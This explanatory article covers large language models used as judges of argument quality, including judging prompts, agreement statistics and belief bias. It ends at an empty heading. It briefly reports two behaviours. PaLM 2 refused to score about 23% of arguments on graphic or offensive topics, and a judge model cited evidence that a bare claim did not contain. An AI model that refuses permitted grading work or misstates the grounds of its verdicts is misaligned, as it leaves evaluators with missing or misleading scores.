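# Large language models as judges of argument quality: bias, its amplification, and self-consistency

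## What a judge of arguments does

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM judge is an LLM whose prompt, or input text, contains instructions to score a piece of writing or choose the better of two. Developers use these judgments to compare systems and train new ones, because a model can grade thousands of texts in the time a person needs for a few. Arguments are hard to grade because, unlike sums, they have no answer key, and trained human annotators often disagree about their quality.

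Researchers already use LLM judges on contested questions. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas in which no action was clearly preferable. Each model reached a decision and gave its reasons. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the pattern of reasoning, such as an argument from consequences, and drew up the critical questions that argumentation theory associates with that pattern. The model being tested answered these questions. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored the answers, but not the decision itself, from 1 to 3 on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant and adequate as grounds.

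In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) adapted a model's advice to each user's values, such as achievement or tradition. To find out whether this made the reasoning worse, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, score the logic of each answer from 1 to 5.

### An example pair and a judging prompt

Take an everyday issue: should the town library open on Sundays? Here are two arguments about it.

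*The supported argument:* "The library should stay closed on Sundays. It tried opening on Sundays for six months last year, and about 40 people came each Sunday, compared with 310 each Saturday. To staff Sundays, it had to drop its Thursday evening session, which 120 people used every week. Some people do work on Saturdays, but they can already pick up books from the lockers outside at any hour."

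*The bare assertion* reads, "The library should open on Sundays. It is simply the right thing to do, and anyone who cares about this town can see that."

To get a verdict on the supported argument, a researcher has to put it into a prompt. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt with all the usual parts. The version below replaces the paper's topic, whether television is better than books, with the library.

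1. An instruction: answer a question about a comment from an online debate forum.
2. The issue: should the town library open on Sundays?
3. The stance: no, it shouldn't.
4. The argument, in full.
5. The name and definition of one dimension of quality, for instance sufficiency: whether the reasons, taken together, are enough to justify the conclusion.
6. The question and the scale: how would you rate the argument on this dimension? 3 is high, 2 medium, 1 low, and a question mark means "cannot judge".

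The model continues the text, and the number it produces is the verdict. One variant of the prompt also asks for an explanation. Because a model usually picks each next word partly at random, a second run of the same prompt can produce a different number. A run can also produce no number. PaLM 2, one of the two 2023 models in that experiment, gave no score in about 23% of cases, mostly because its content policies blocked arguments on graphic or offensive topics.

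Newer prompts are much more detailed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's prompt splits the advice into a recommendation and a reason, and the judge assesses only whether the reason supports the recommendation. The judge must not reward an answer for being kind, cautious or conventional. The prompt sets out eight steps and describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. In the last step before scoring, the judge checks whether the same reasoning would earn the same score in defence of a different stance. The judge must also list unsupported claims, ignored trade-offs and contradictions, so that a reader can see what the score is based on, or at least what basis the model gives for it.

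### What counts as a good argument

Most researchers take the definition in the prompt from *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017). The paper surveys theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and sorts them into three main dimensions and eleven sub-dimensions, with overall quality as a fifteenth dimension. In the table below, a premise is a reason that the author offers for the conclusion.

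| Dimension | Sub-dimension | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logical) | Local acceptability | Is each premise worth believing? |
| | Local relevance | Does each premise count for or against the conclusion? |
| | Local sufficiency | Do the premises together give enough reason to draw the conclusion? |
| Effectiveness (rhetorical) | Credibility | Does the author come across as worth trusting? |
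| | Emotional appeal | Do the feelings it stirs make the audience more open to the argument? |
| | Clarity | Is the language correct, unambiguous, no more complicated than necessary, and on topic? |
| | Appropriateness | Does the style fit the issue and help credibility and feeling? |
| | Arrangement | Do the issue, the arguments and the conclusion come in the right order? |
| Reasonableness (dialectical) | Global acceptability | Would the whole audience accept these arguments as worth considering, and the way the author puts them? |
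| | Global relevance | Does it help people to settle the issue? |
| | Global sufficiency | Does it answer the objections one could expect? |

The "local" questions concern an argument's premises and conclusion. The "global" ones concern the wider discussion and the people in it. The supported argument does well on both because its visitor numbers are relevant to the conclusion and it addresses the obvious objection about people who work on Saturdays. The bare assertion fails on local sufficiency because its only reason restates the conclusion in more emotional terms. Yet it is short, grammatical and easy to follow, so a fair judge could give it a high score for clarity. Which argument scores higher, and by how much, depends on the dimension named in the prompt.

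The taxonomy uses acceptability rather than truth as a criterion for premises because the truth of a premise is often unclear in everyday disputes. Whether a judge should still mark down false premises is disputed. Effectiveness is also easy to confuse with merit, because people may call an argument "strong" when it persuades or when it deserves to. Wachsmuth and colleagues left "strength" out of the taxonomy for this reason. A prompt that asks an LLM judge which argument is "stronger" reintroduces this ambiguity.

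Wachsmuth and colleagues tested the taxonomy by having three experts score 320 short texts from debate portals from 1 to 3 on all fifteen dimensions. In the 304 texts that all three experts accepted as arguments, overall quality correlated at .84 with cogency, .81 with effectiveness and .86 with reasonableness, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They read this as support for the taxonomy, but the correlations could also arise if each expert formed one general impression of a text and let it influence every score. The finer dimensions were less closely related. Clarity correlated at only .37 with local sufficiency, so a judge that in practice grades clear writing will be a poor guide to whether the reasons suffice.

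In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) review 103 datasets of scored arguments and report that this is still the scheme researchers adopt most often. They add a fourth group, deliberative norms, which includes civility and regard for the common good.

### Rating and pairwise comparison

A judge can give its verdict as a rating or as a pairwise comparison. For a rating, it reads one argument and scores it, as in the prompt above. For a pairwise comparison, it reads two arguments on the same issue and answers "A", "B" or, if the prompt allows it, "tie".

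Rating 100 arguments takes only 100 verdicts, and each rating assesses an argument on its own. But nothing fixes the difference between a 5 and a 6, and a judge may rarely use the ends of the scale. When Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the experts' definitions, its scores clustered at "medium". Comparison avoids these problems because choosing between two arguments is easier than placing one on a scale. It can't show whether the winner is any good, though, since the bare assertion would beat a string of insults.

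The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of arguments. Webis (2020), a German research group, published a corpus of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, about 64 per topic. Comparing every argument with every other on its topic would take roughly 40,000 pairs for each dimension. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) gave the 13,952 pairs supplied with the corpus to 12 openly available models, three times each, and took the majority answer.

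They then turned the answers into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method. It gives each argument a strength, written γ, and assumes that

P(argument i beats argument j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j).

If the supported argument has strength 4 and the bare assertion strength 1, the first should win 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of their comparisons. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts, so it can rank two arguments that were never compared directly. Ocampo and colleagues counted a tie as one win for each side.

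### Inconsistency, bias and validity

Verdicts can be wrong in ways that need different remedies. Suppose a panel of experts rates the library arguments for local sufficiency on a scale from 1 to 7 and settles on 6 for the supported argument and 2 for the bare assertion. Three hypothetical judges then each rate both arguments five times.

| Judge | Supported argument | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
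| Erratic judge | 7, 5, 6, 7, 5 | 1, 3, 2, 1, 3 |
| Judge that leans towards Sunday opening | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Judge that grades clarity | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |

The erratic judge shows random inconsistency, meaning its verdicts vary between runs of the same question. Its average scores are 6 and 2, the same as the experts' scores, so averaging repeated runs corrects the problem.

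Bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by something that should not affect them. The judge that leans towards Sunday opening always adds points to arguments for it and takes points off arguments against it, so repeating the judgement would give the same wrong answer.

Validity is the degree to which verdicts track the quality they are meant to measure. Scatter and bias both reduce it, as does grading the wrong quality. The clarity judge, for example, is asked to assess sufficiency but grades clarity, which is a real but different merit.

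The leaning judge and the clarity judge return identical scores, so repeating the scoring can't distinguish them, but changing the conclusion can. If we rewrite the bare assertion to demand, in otherwise the same words, that the library stay closed, the leaning judge's score drops from 5 because it had rewarded the conclusion, while the clarity judge's score stays at 5. Tests for bias generally change one feature that should make no difference, hold the rest fixed, and check whether the verdict changes. A test of validity needs something from outside the judge, such as expert scores or a flaw that the experimenter has planted in the argument.

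That outside standard is open to challenge. Romberg and colleagues hold that argument quality is unavoidably subjective, with no single ground truth, and that several assessments of one argument can all be valid. If they are right, an LLM judge whose score differs from the human average may just match a minority of reasonable readers. The objection is strongest for dimensions such as emotional appeal, which depend on the audience. It is weaker for the library pair, because it is hard to imagine a reader who finds the bare assertion better supported.

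In real data, the faults occur together. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 52 people rate a sample of the advice on the same five-point scale that their judge, GPT-4o, used. The people's ratings averaged 4.01 and GPT-4o's averaged 3.75. A judge that is equally strict with everyone does little harm to a ranking, but here the gap was 0.13 points for ordinary advice and 0.47 for advice from the version of the model most heavily adapted to the user's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge marked down some values, including power and achievement, despite its instructions. However, the figures would look the same if the adaptation had damaged the reasoning and the human raters had missed it. Telling these explanations apart would require pairs of answers with the same reasoning but different values.

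### Measuring agreement

Most tests of a judge compare its verdicts with a person's, with another judge's, or with its own on another occasion. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the two verdicts match. It makes raters look more reliable than they are whenever one verdict is much more common than the other.

Suppose two judges each mark 100 arguments as sufficient or insufficient.

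| | Judge 2: sufficient | Judge 2: insufficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: sufficient | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge 1: insufficient | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 arguments, or 90%. But each judge says "sufficient" nine times in ten, so they would often agree even if neither read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement one would expect by chance. By chance both would say "sufficient" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases and "insufficient" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes p_e = 0.82. Then κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value means that the raters agree less often than chance. The modest figure fits the table: at least one judge called 15 arguments insufficient,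 and they agreed on only five of those. Had the verdicts split evenly, with 45 arguments in each agreeing cell, the same 90% would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappas from samples with very different mixes of good and bad arguments are therefore hard to compare.

Correcting for chance agreement matters for published figures. The two judges in the moral-dilemma experiment agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed on any count, and Henselmans and colleagues offer that percentage as validation. But only 18.2% of the scored defences failed. If each judge failed defences at that rate, chance alone would produce about 70% agreement, and kappa would be near 0.65, which is respectable but less impressive than the percentage. The same judges agreed on 99.1% of individual scores, where failing marks were even rarer.

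Plain kappa treats a 1 against a 5 as no worse than a 4 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps as larger disagreements, which suits rating scales. Krippendorff's alpha can do the same, and it also copes with more than two raters and with missing scores. Its formula starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement one would expect if the scores were dealt out at random. In the table above D_o is 0.10. Two verdicts drawn at random from the pool of 200 would differ with probability 0.181, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

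Wachsmuth and colleagues used alpha for their three experts, and their results for global sufficiency show how much the two kinds of measure can differ. At least two of the three experts gave the same score on 98.0% of the texts, but alpha was .27 even for the pair who agreed most. Few of the texts answered any counterargument, and only one of the 304 got the top score from a majority, so the experts were in effect choosing between "low" and "medium", and with two options at least two of three experts must agree.

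## Agreement between LLM and human verdicts

Researchers usually test an LLM judge of arguments by comparing its verdicts with people's. But people often disagree about how good an argument is, which limits what the comparison can show.

### Adding an LLM to a panel of experts

In an early comparison, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 score 304 arguments that Wachsmuth and colleagues' experts had already scored. The experts agreed with one another at an overall alpha of 0.40, and across the fifteen dimensions alpha ranged from 0.17 for appropriateness and global sufficiency to 0.45 for reasonableness. The researchers also recruited 108 students with no background in the field, who worked from simplified definitions and reached 0.37. That figure is inflated because, for the 163 arguments that more than three students had scored, the researchers kept the three sets of scores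 that agreed best. Repeated runs of a single model agreed far more closely, with overall alphas from 0.73 to 0.99, but this consistency does not show that the scores were correct.

The comparison between models and people used only the arguments to which all three experts, or all three students, had given the same score. For the experts, this left 134 arguments for overall quality and 53 for appropriateness. PaLM 2's highest alpha with people was 0.71, while GPT-3.5 disagreed with the experts about local and global sufficiency more often than chance would predict. Unanimous scores give a clear standard for comparison, but the arguments that receive them are probably also the easy ones to judge, so these results may not hold for the rest.

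Mirzakhmedova and colleagues then added runs of a model to the expert panel, counting each run as another person, and recalculated alpha. Five runs of PaLM 2 raised it from 0.40 to 0.50, and they concluded that LLMs can be valuable additional annotators. However, alpha can rise even if the added runs are worthless, as long as they agree with each other. Suppose three experts and an LLM judge decide whether the reasons in four arguments are sufficient.

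| Argument | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes |

The LLM judge matches each expert on two arguments out of four, which is no better than tossing a coin. The experts split on arguments 2 and 3, with two of the three pairs of experts disagreeing on each. Observed disagreement is therefore 4/12, or 0.33. Expected disagreement is 0.55, so the experts' alpha is 0.39.

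Adding one run of the LLM judge, which performs no better than chance, lowers alpha to 0.22. Adding four more identical runs raises alpha to 0.41, and with ten runs it would reach 0.60, though the judge is no more accurate. Alpha rises because runs of the same judge always give the same verdict. With five runs, each argument has eight verdicts, which form 28 pairs, and ten of those pairs consist of two runs of the judge.

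The same arithmetic accounts for the published rise. If the members of a panel use the scores in similar proportions, the panel's alpha is roughly the average of the alphas for all its pairs. For three experts and k runs of a model, that gives

α ≈ [3 × 0.40 + 3k × a + ½k(k − 1) × r] / [½(k + 3)(k + 2)],

where a is the alpha between an expert and a run, and r is the alpha between two runs. One run of PaLM 2 lowered the panel's alpha to 0.37, which implies that a is 0.34. When the prompt asked for an explanation, PaLM 2's runs agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.78. Setting r to 0.77 gives 0.40, 0.44, 0.47 and 0.50 for two, three, four and five runs, exactly the published figures. For GPT-3.5 with the simplified definitions, setting a to 0.20 and r to 0.76 reproduces the published dip to 0.30 and the recovery to 0.42.

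Five runs are therefore no better evidence of agreement with the experts than one. PaLM 2's agreement with an expert was about 0.34, not far below the 0.40 between experts, while GPT-3.5's was only about 0.20.

### Rankings from pairwise verdicts

Ocampo and colleagues compared their models' Bradley–Terry rankings of the Webis arguments with rankings based on people's verdicts on the same pairs. The 12 models were mostly 2024 releases with 7 to 104 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The prompt asked which argument in a pair was logically, rhetorically or dialectically stronger.

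To see how the method finds each argument's strength, γ, we can add a third argument to the two about the library: "The library should open on Sundays because many people work on the other six days." Suppose readers compare each pair 15 times.

| Pair | Wins |
|---|---|
| Supported argument against one-reason argument | 10 to 5 |
| One-reason argument against bare assertion | 10 to 5 |
| Supported argument against bare assertion | 12 to 3 |

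Start with every strength at 1 and then repeatedly replace each one with

γ_i = W_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (γ_i + γ_j)],

where W_i is the number of comparisons that argument i won and n_ij is the number between i and j. In the first round, the supported argument gets 22 / (15/2 + 15/2), or 1.47. The one-reason argument gets 15/15, or 1, and the bare assertion 8/15, or 0.53. Only the ratios matter, and after more rounds they settle at 4 : 2 : 1. With these strengths, the supported argument should win 15 × 4/6 = 10 comparisons against the one-reason argument and 15 × 4/5 = 12 against the bare assertion, as it did. Real verdicts rarely fit so neatly, and the method then finds the closest fit.

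Suppose an LLM judge's verdicts put the one-reason argument first, the supported argument second and the bare assertion last. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

Ocampo and colleagues' best model, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, did about as well as this imaginary judge. It reached a tau of 0.327 when the prompt included three worked examples, which means it put about two-thirds of pairs in the same order as people did, where guessing would get half. Its correlation with the human ranking was 0.47 on strengths (Pearson's) and 0.48 on ranks (Spearman's). Smaller models usually did worse, and asking a model to work through the sub-dimensions didn't consistently help. Llama's Pearson correlations for the logical, rhetorical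 and dialectical dimensions were nearly identical, at 0.474, 0.476 and 0.469. A single general impression could explain all three, as it could for Wachsmuth and colleagues' experts.

They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for this model. That is hard to reconcile with its raw agreement of 52.93%, because chance alone produces a lot of agreement when there are only three possible answers. In the logical comparisons, people chose A 44.6% of the time, B 41.0% and "tie" 14.4%. Llama chose A 64.7% of the time, B 31.4% and "tie" 3.8%. Chance agreement is therefore

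p_e = 0.446 × 0.647 + 0.410 × 0.314 + 0.144 × 0.038 = 0.42,

and with observed agreement of 0.53, kappa is (0.53 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.19. The other two dimensions give almost the same result.

Ocampo and colleagues give no formula for their kappa, but their baselines confirm that it does not correct for chance in the usual way. Always answering "A" scores 0.41 to 0.44, and answering at random scores about 0.29. Ordinary kappa would be at or near zero for both. Mistral-22B, which chose B about nine times in ten without worked examples, scores 0.38 even though its ranking correlates slightly negatively with the human one. The 0.19 figure is a better guide to how often Llama and a person agree on a single pair.

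The ranking looks better than the single verdicts partly because each argument appears in about 22 comparisons, so some errors cancel out. Llama also lost some agreement because it almost never declared a tie.

### Debate speeches with fifteen raters each

The Webis corpus has only one person's verdict for each pair. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) uses scores from 15 people per speech for 631 opening debate speeches of about 600 words each. The raters scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each was a good opening speech for its side. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches. Six automated systems produced the rest, some by writing new text and some by combining arguments that people had written.

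Sternlicht and colleagues compared 23 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with human raters in two ways. First, they calculated weighted kappa for pairs of people who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, then replaced one member of each pair with an LLM judge and calculated it again. Several models agreed with the remaining person about as well as the replaced person had, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed more closely. Second, they calculated a version of Kendall's tau between each model's scores and the average of the 15 human scores.

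The two measures sometimes ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B but a lower tau. This can happen because kappa depends on the scores themselves, while tau depends only on their order. If people score four speeches 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, tau is a perfect 1, but kappa with linear weights is only 0.33. A lenient judge that ranks speeches poorly can therefore get a higher kappa than a strict judge that ranks them well.

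The strong models were stricter with some speeches than with others. Qwen-2.5-72B and the human judges both gave the human debaters' speeches an average of about 4. But Qwen gave speeches written by GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human judges' average for the same speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging 15 people's scores smooths out extremes that remain in a single judge's scores. That could explain one unusually harsh model, but the other strong models showed a similar pattern. A developer who used these scores to compare two systems could rank them correctly but greatly overestimate the gap between them.

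The mix of sources also makes a good rank correlation easier to achieve, because a judge can get much of the order right just by distinguishing an expert's speech from GPT-2's, which is easier than telling good speeches from slightly better ones. When Sternlicht and colleagues had five of the best judges score new speeches by GPT-4.1, all five rated them above the human experts' speeches. No people scored the new speeches, so it is unclear whether the judges would agree with people about text this polished.

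### Predicting whether a reply changed someone's mind

Human verdicts can be based on whether an argument changed someone's view, rather than on scores, which invite people to guess at a standard. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. They showed each reply separately to eight models and told each model to act as the original poster and decide whether the reply had changed its view.

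Kappa between the models and the posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model tested. Exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement is 50% regardless of how a model answers. These kappas therefore correspond to accuracies of about 54% for GPT-4o-mini and 59% for GPT-5.5.

The models differed more in the kind of errors they made than in the number. Of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's verdicts, 37.6% were false reports of a changed mind and 8.0% were missed changes. When the prompt instead asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, 8.6% were false reports and 38.2% were missed changes. The new prompt made the model less likely to report a change but no better at identifying which replies had changed the poster's mind, and its total error rate barely moved, from 45.6% to 46.8%.

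These low figures are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not ask other people to predict the posters' reactions, so nobody knows how far above 59% a perceptive human reader would get. A delta records one person's response, which depends on what that person already knew and cared about, and the models saw only the post. The labels also contain errors. A reply without a delta may have persuaded the poster later in the exchange, and a small concession counts the same as a complete reversal. Because a poor argument can change someone's mind, a delta measures an argument's effect on one reader, not its cogency.

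There is still evidence of a real difference between the models and the posters. The models agreed with each other more than with people, with kappas from 0.190 to 0.548. This could just mean that the human labels are noisy and the models' are not. But Chen and colleagues also found that replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post's were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. Random errors in the labels would weaken such a relationship but would not tend to reverse it. Purely emotional replies also persuaded people more often than the models (42% of the time versus 24%), although there were only about 60 of them among the 6,032 replies.

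### A majority that few people match

A persuasion study in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to contradict these results. They generated arguments for banning single-use plastics with an open model, Qwen3-30B, and used GPT-5-mini to judge which were better. To check the judge, they recruited 288 people online and had each choose the better argument in 10 pairs from a pool of 50. Two people who saw the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time, and alpha was 0.118. Yet GPT-5-mini matched the majority's choice on 72.0% of the pairs.

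How can a model match people better than they match each other? It is being compared with a majority and not with an individual, and matching a majority is easier. Suppose that a share p of readers prefers the first argument in a pair. Two readers drawn at random agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 0.56 when p is about 0.67 or 0.33. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair, the split would therefore be about two to one, and the average participant would side with the majority about 67% of the time. If some pairs were closer than others, that percentage would be lower.

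The fair comparison is therefore 72% for GPT-5-mini against at most about 67% for a typical person. GPT-5-mini matched the majority on 36 of only 50 pairs, so the 95% margin of error on its 72% is about 12 percentage points either way. GPT-5-mini was probably about as good as a typical participant at picking the majority's choice, and may have been better.

For a more direct comparison, Bamberger and colleagues also left out one person at a time and checked whether that person or the LLM agreed better with everyone else. The LLM did at least as well 84.1% of the time. This is good evidence that it could replace a randomly chosen participant, but that is easy to achieve when participants barely agree with one another. The result also covers only one topic and one source of arguments.

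The remaining 14 pairs, where GPT-5-mini sided with the minority, are hard to interpret without knowing how the votes split. Asking another group might reverse a majority of 30 to 28, but almost certainly not one of 50 to 8. Counting matches with the majority gives both cases equal weight. Bamberger and colleagues also found a significant correlation between the model's choices and the share of people who preferred each argument, a measure that reflects the size of each majority.

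### What human labels can establish

Low agreement between individuals does not make human labels useless. If people differ because each makes independent errors around a shared opinion, averaging cancels the errors. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how fast this happens. If the reliability of one person's verdict is r, the reliability of the average of k people is

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

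Reliability here means the correlation one would expect between the averages of two separate panels of that size. Its square root is the highest correlation that a perfect judge, one that knew the whole population's average opinion, could be expected to reach with the panel's average. Using the alpha of 0.118 from the plastics study as a rough value for r gives the following:

| People per pair | Reliability of their average | Ceiling for a perfect judge |
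|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 58 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Each pair in that study had about 58 human verdicts, so the study measured the group's average preference well even though individuals barely agreed with each other. With only one verdict per pair, even a judge that always matched the group's preference would have had a mediocre agreement score.

Ocampo and colleagues' results are hard to interpret because the Webis corpus has only one person's verdict per pair, so we can't directly measure how far its annotators agree. If the human ranking had a reliability of 0.5, the highest possible correlation with it would be 0.71, and Llama's 0.47 would be two-thirds of that. If the reliability were 0.9, the maximum would be 0.95, and Llama would reach only half of it. We therefore can't tell from the published correlation whether Llama is a weak judge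 or a fairly good one compared against noisy labels.

Human raters agree more closely on some tasks other than judging arguments. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 generated responses on such a task, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. If an LLM judge's ratings differ from those of a panel like this, disagreement among the raters is unlikely to be the reason.

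Averaging also assumes there is a shared opinion to recover. Suppose that 60% of the town's readers care most about what Sunday opening costs and 40% about who can use the library. A large panel will reliably prefer the arguments about cost. An LLM judge that prefers the arguments about access will be marked wrong every time, although 40% of readers agree with it. More raters would make the majority's preference more certain without showing that the minority is mistaken. Romberg and colleagues' view that several assessments of an argument can be valid applies here.

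Agreement can also depend on who the human raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five paid online crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average scores were reliable, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the low correlation. The experts' scores predicted those averages no better than the LLM judge's did, and using a judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The two panels seem to have valued different qualities in the summaries.

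Mirzakhmedova and colleagues' data on arguments show signs of the same problem as the data on summaries. Pooling the experts and the students gave an alpha of 0.25, lower than for either group alone. GPT-3.5 agreed more with the experts when its prompt contained the experts' definitions, and more with the students when it contained the simplified ones. Anyone claiming that an LLM judge "agrees with humans" about arguments therefore needs to specify which humans and what instructions they had.

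Human labels are most useful for finding systematic differences between LLM and human verdicts, because random disagreement among people doesn't consistently push scores in one direction. Two examples are the low marks for GPT-2's speeches and the models' resistance to replies with new vocabulary. These differences show that the judges respond to something differently from people, but they don't show who is right. For example, GPT-2's speeches may have deserved a 1.5.

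## The judge's own beliefs

A judge can score an argument partly by whether the judge accepts its conclusion, which is one reason its verdicts can differ from people's. Psychologists call this belief bias. (A model's "belief" here means a claim it tends to treat as true.) The classic experiments used syllogisms, short formal arguments whose validity depends only on their form. An example of an invalid one is "All roses need water. All plants need water. So all roses are plants." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Replacing roses with dogs makes this obvious: "All dogs need water. All plants need water. So all dogs are plants." Anyone who accepts the first argument and rejects the second is judging by the conclusion, because both have the same form.

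LLMs make the same mistake. In a case from *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model declared an argument for "No birds are cows" valid although the premises did not support it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often led to the same error by a longer route. SemEval-2026, a competition for language-processing systems, included a task with 960 syllogisms in which validity and believability vary independently. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), each system's score is

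accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where CE, the content effect, measures how far the system's verdicts depend on believability. A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy as its score.

Everyday arguments don't allow such a clean test. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* that these arguments are all invalid by formal standards, because their premises never guarantee the conclusion. Their quality depends on their content, so a judge has to consider what they claim, and this makes it harder to tell when belief has distorted the score.

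### A claim and its negation

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing texts that take different sides but are otherwise as similar as possible. Its dataset has 27,756 persuasive arguments about 1,263 claims, of which 473 are matters of opinion, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful, such as stereotypes. It includes both bare one-sentence assertions and fuller arguments for opposing sides. Fifteen models rated how persuasive the texts were, from 1 to 7.

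The simplest test uses a claim and its negation. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Neither sentence contains evidence, and human raters gave both a 1. The model's explanation for the 6 cited the sentence's "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus".

The gap is the negation's score minus the original claim's score. For the bleach pair, it is 5 points. On harmful claims, with the first of four prompts, the average gap ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B, and was 1.57 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the models were small open ones with 4 to 32 billion parameters, but greater size doesn't seem to eliminate the gap. DeepSeek v3.2, a far larger model from late 2025, had a gap of 2.51. The largest average gap, on misinformation, was 3.4 points, more than half of the six-point distance between the lowest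 and highest scores.

Adding "not" to a sentence may change its tone as well as its position. A denial often sounds more cautious than an assertion, so a judge that favored cautious sentences would produce a gap even if it had no belief about bleach. Results from the bare claims alone can't rule this out.

Zahraei and colleagues also tried to remove the gap by changing the prompt. One of the four versions told the judge to assess the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None of the versions removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation, and the instruction to set agreement aside widened the gap in 35–43% of conditions. Zahraei and colleagues also report that a bare assertion that fitted a model's beliefs could score higher than a well-crafted argument for the other side, even when the prompt asked about rhetoric alone. The hypothetical judge that leaned towards Sunday opening made the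 same error when it preferred the bare assertion about the library to the supported argument.

### The same essay with a different conclusion

Ratings of single sentences might not generalize to longer texts, so Zahraei and colleagues ran three more tests with 200 claims, half of them misinformation and half harmful stereotypes. They ran each test on seven models.

In the essay test, the judge rated the quality of well-written essays that had the same structure but reached opposite conclusions. In the debate test, two speakers gave speeches with the same structure, one for the true side and the other for the false side, and the researchers swapped the speakers' positions to control for order effects. In the fact-checking test, the judge received an authoritative-looking document that supported a false claim, and the researchers counted how often the judge's verdict contradicted the document.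 Results for all three tests have been published for four models.

| Model | Essay: change in score for a harmful conclusion | Debate: advantage of the true side, harmful claims | Fact-checking: document overridden, misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −3.40 | +2.22 | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2.76 | +2.05 | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B | −0.76 | +0.36 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | +0.62 | 89% |

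All four models were biased in the same direction in all three tests, but by very different amounts. Llama hardly marked essays down for a harmful conclusion, yet it overrode the document almost as often as Gemma did. So a developer who finds little belief bias in a judge's essay grades can't assume the judge will be fair in another task. The size of the bias also depends on the prompt. Adding a request for explicit reasoning to OLMo's debate prompt increased the true side's advantage from 0.36 to 2.86 points.

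The essay and debate results are more worrying than the fact-checking ones. A sensible reader should doubt an official-looking document in favour of drinking bleach. Overriding the document is a mistake if the task is to report what it supports, but not if the task is to decide what is true.

### Explanations that mention the missing evidence

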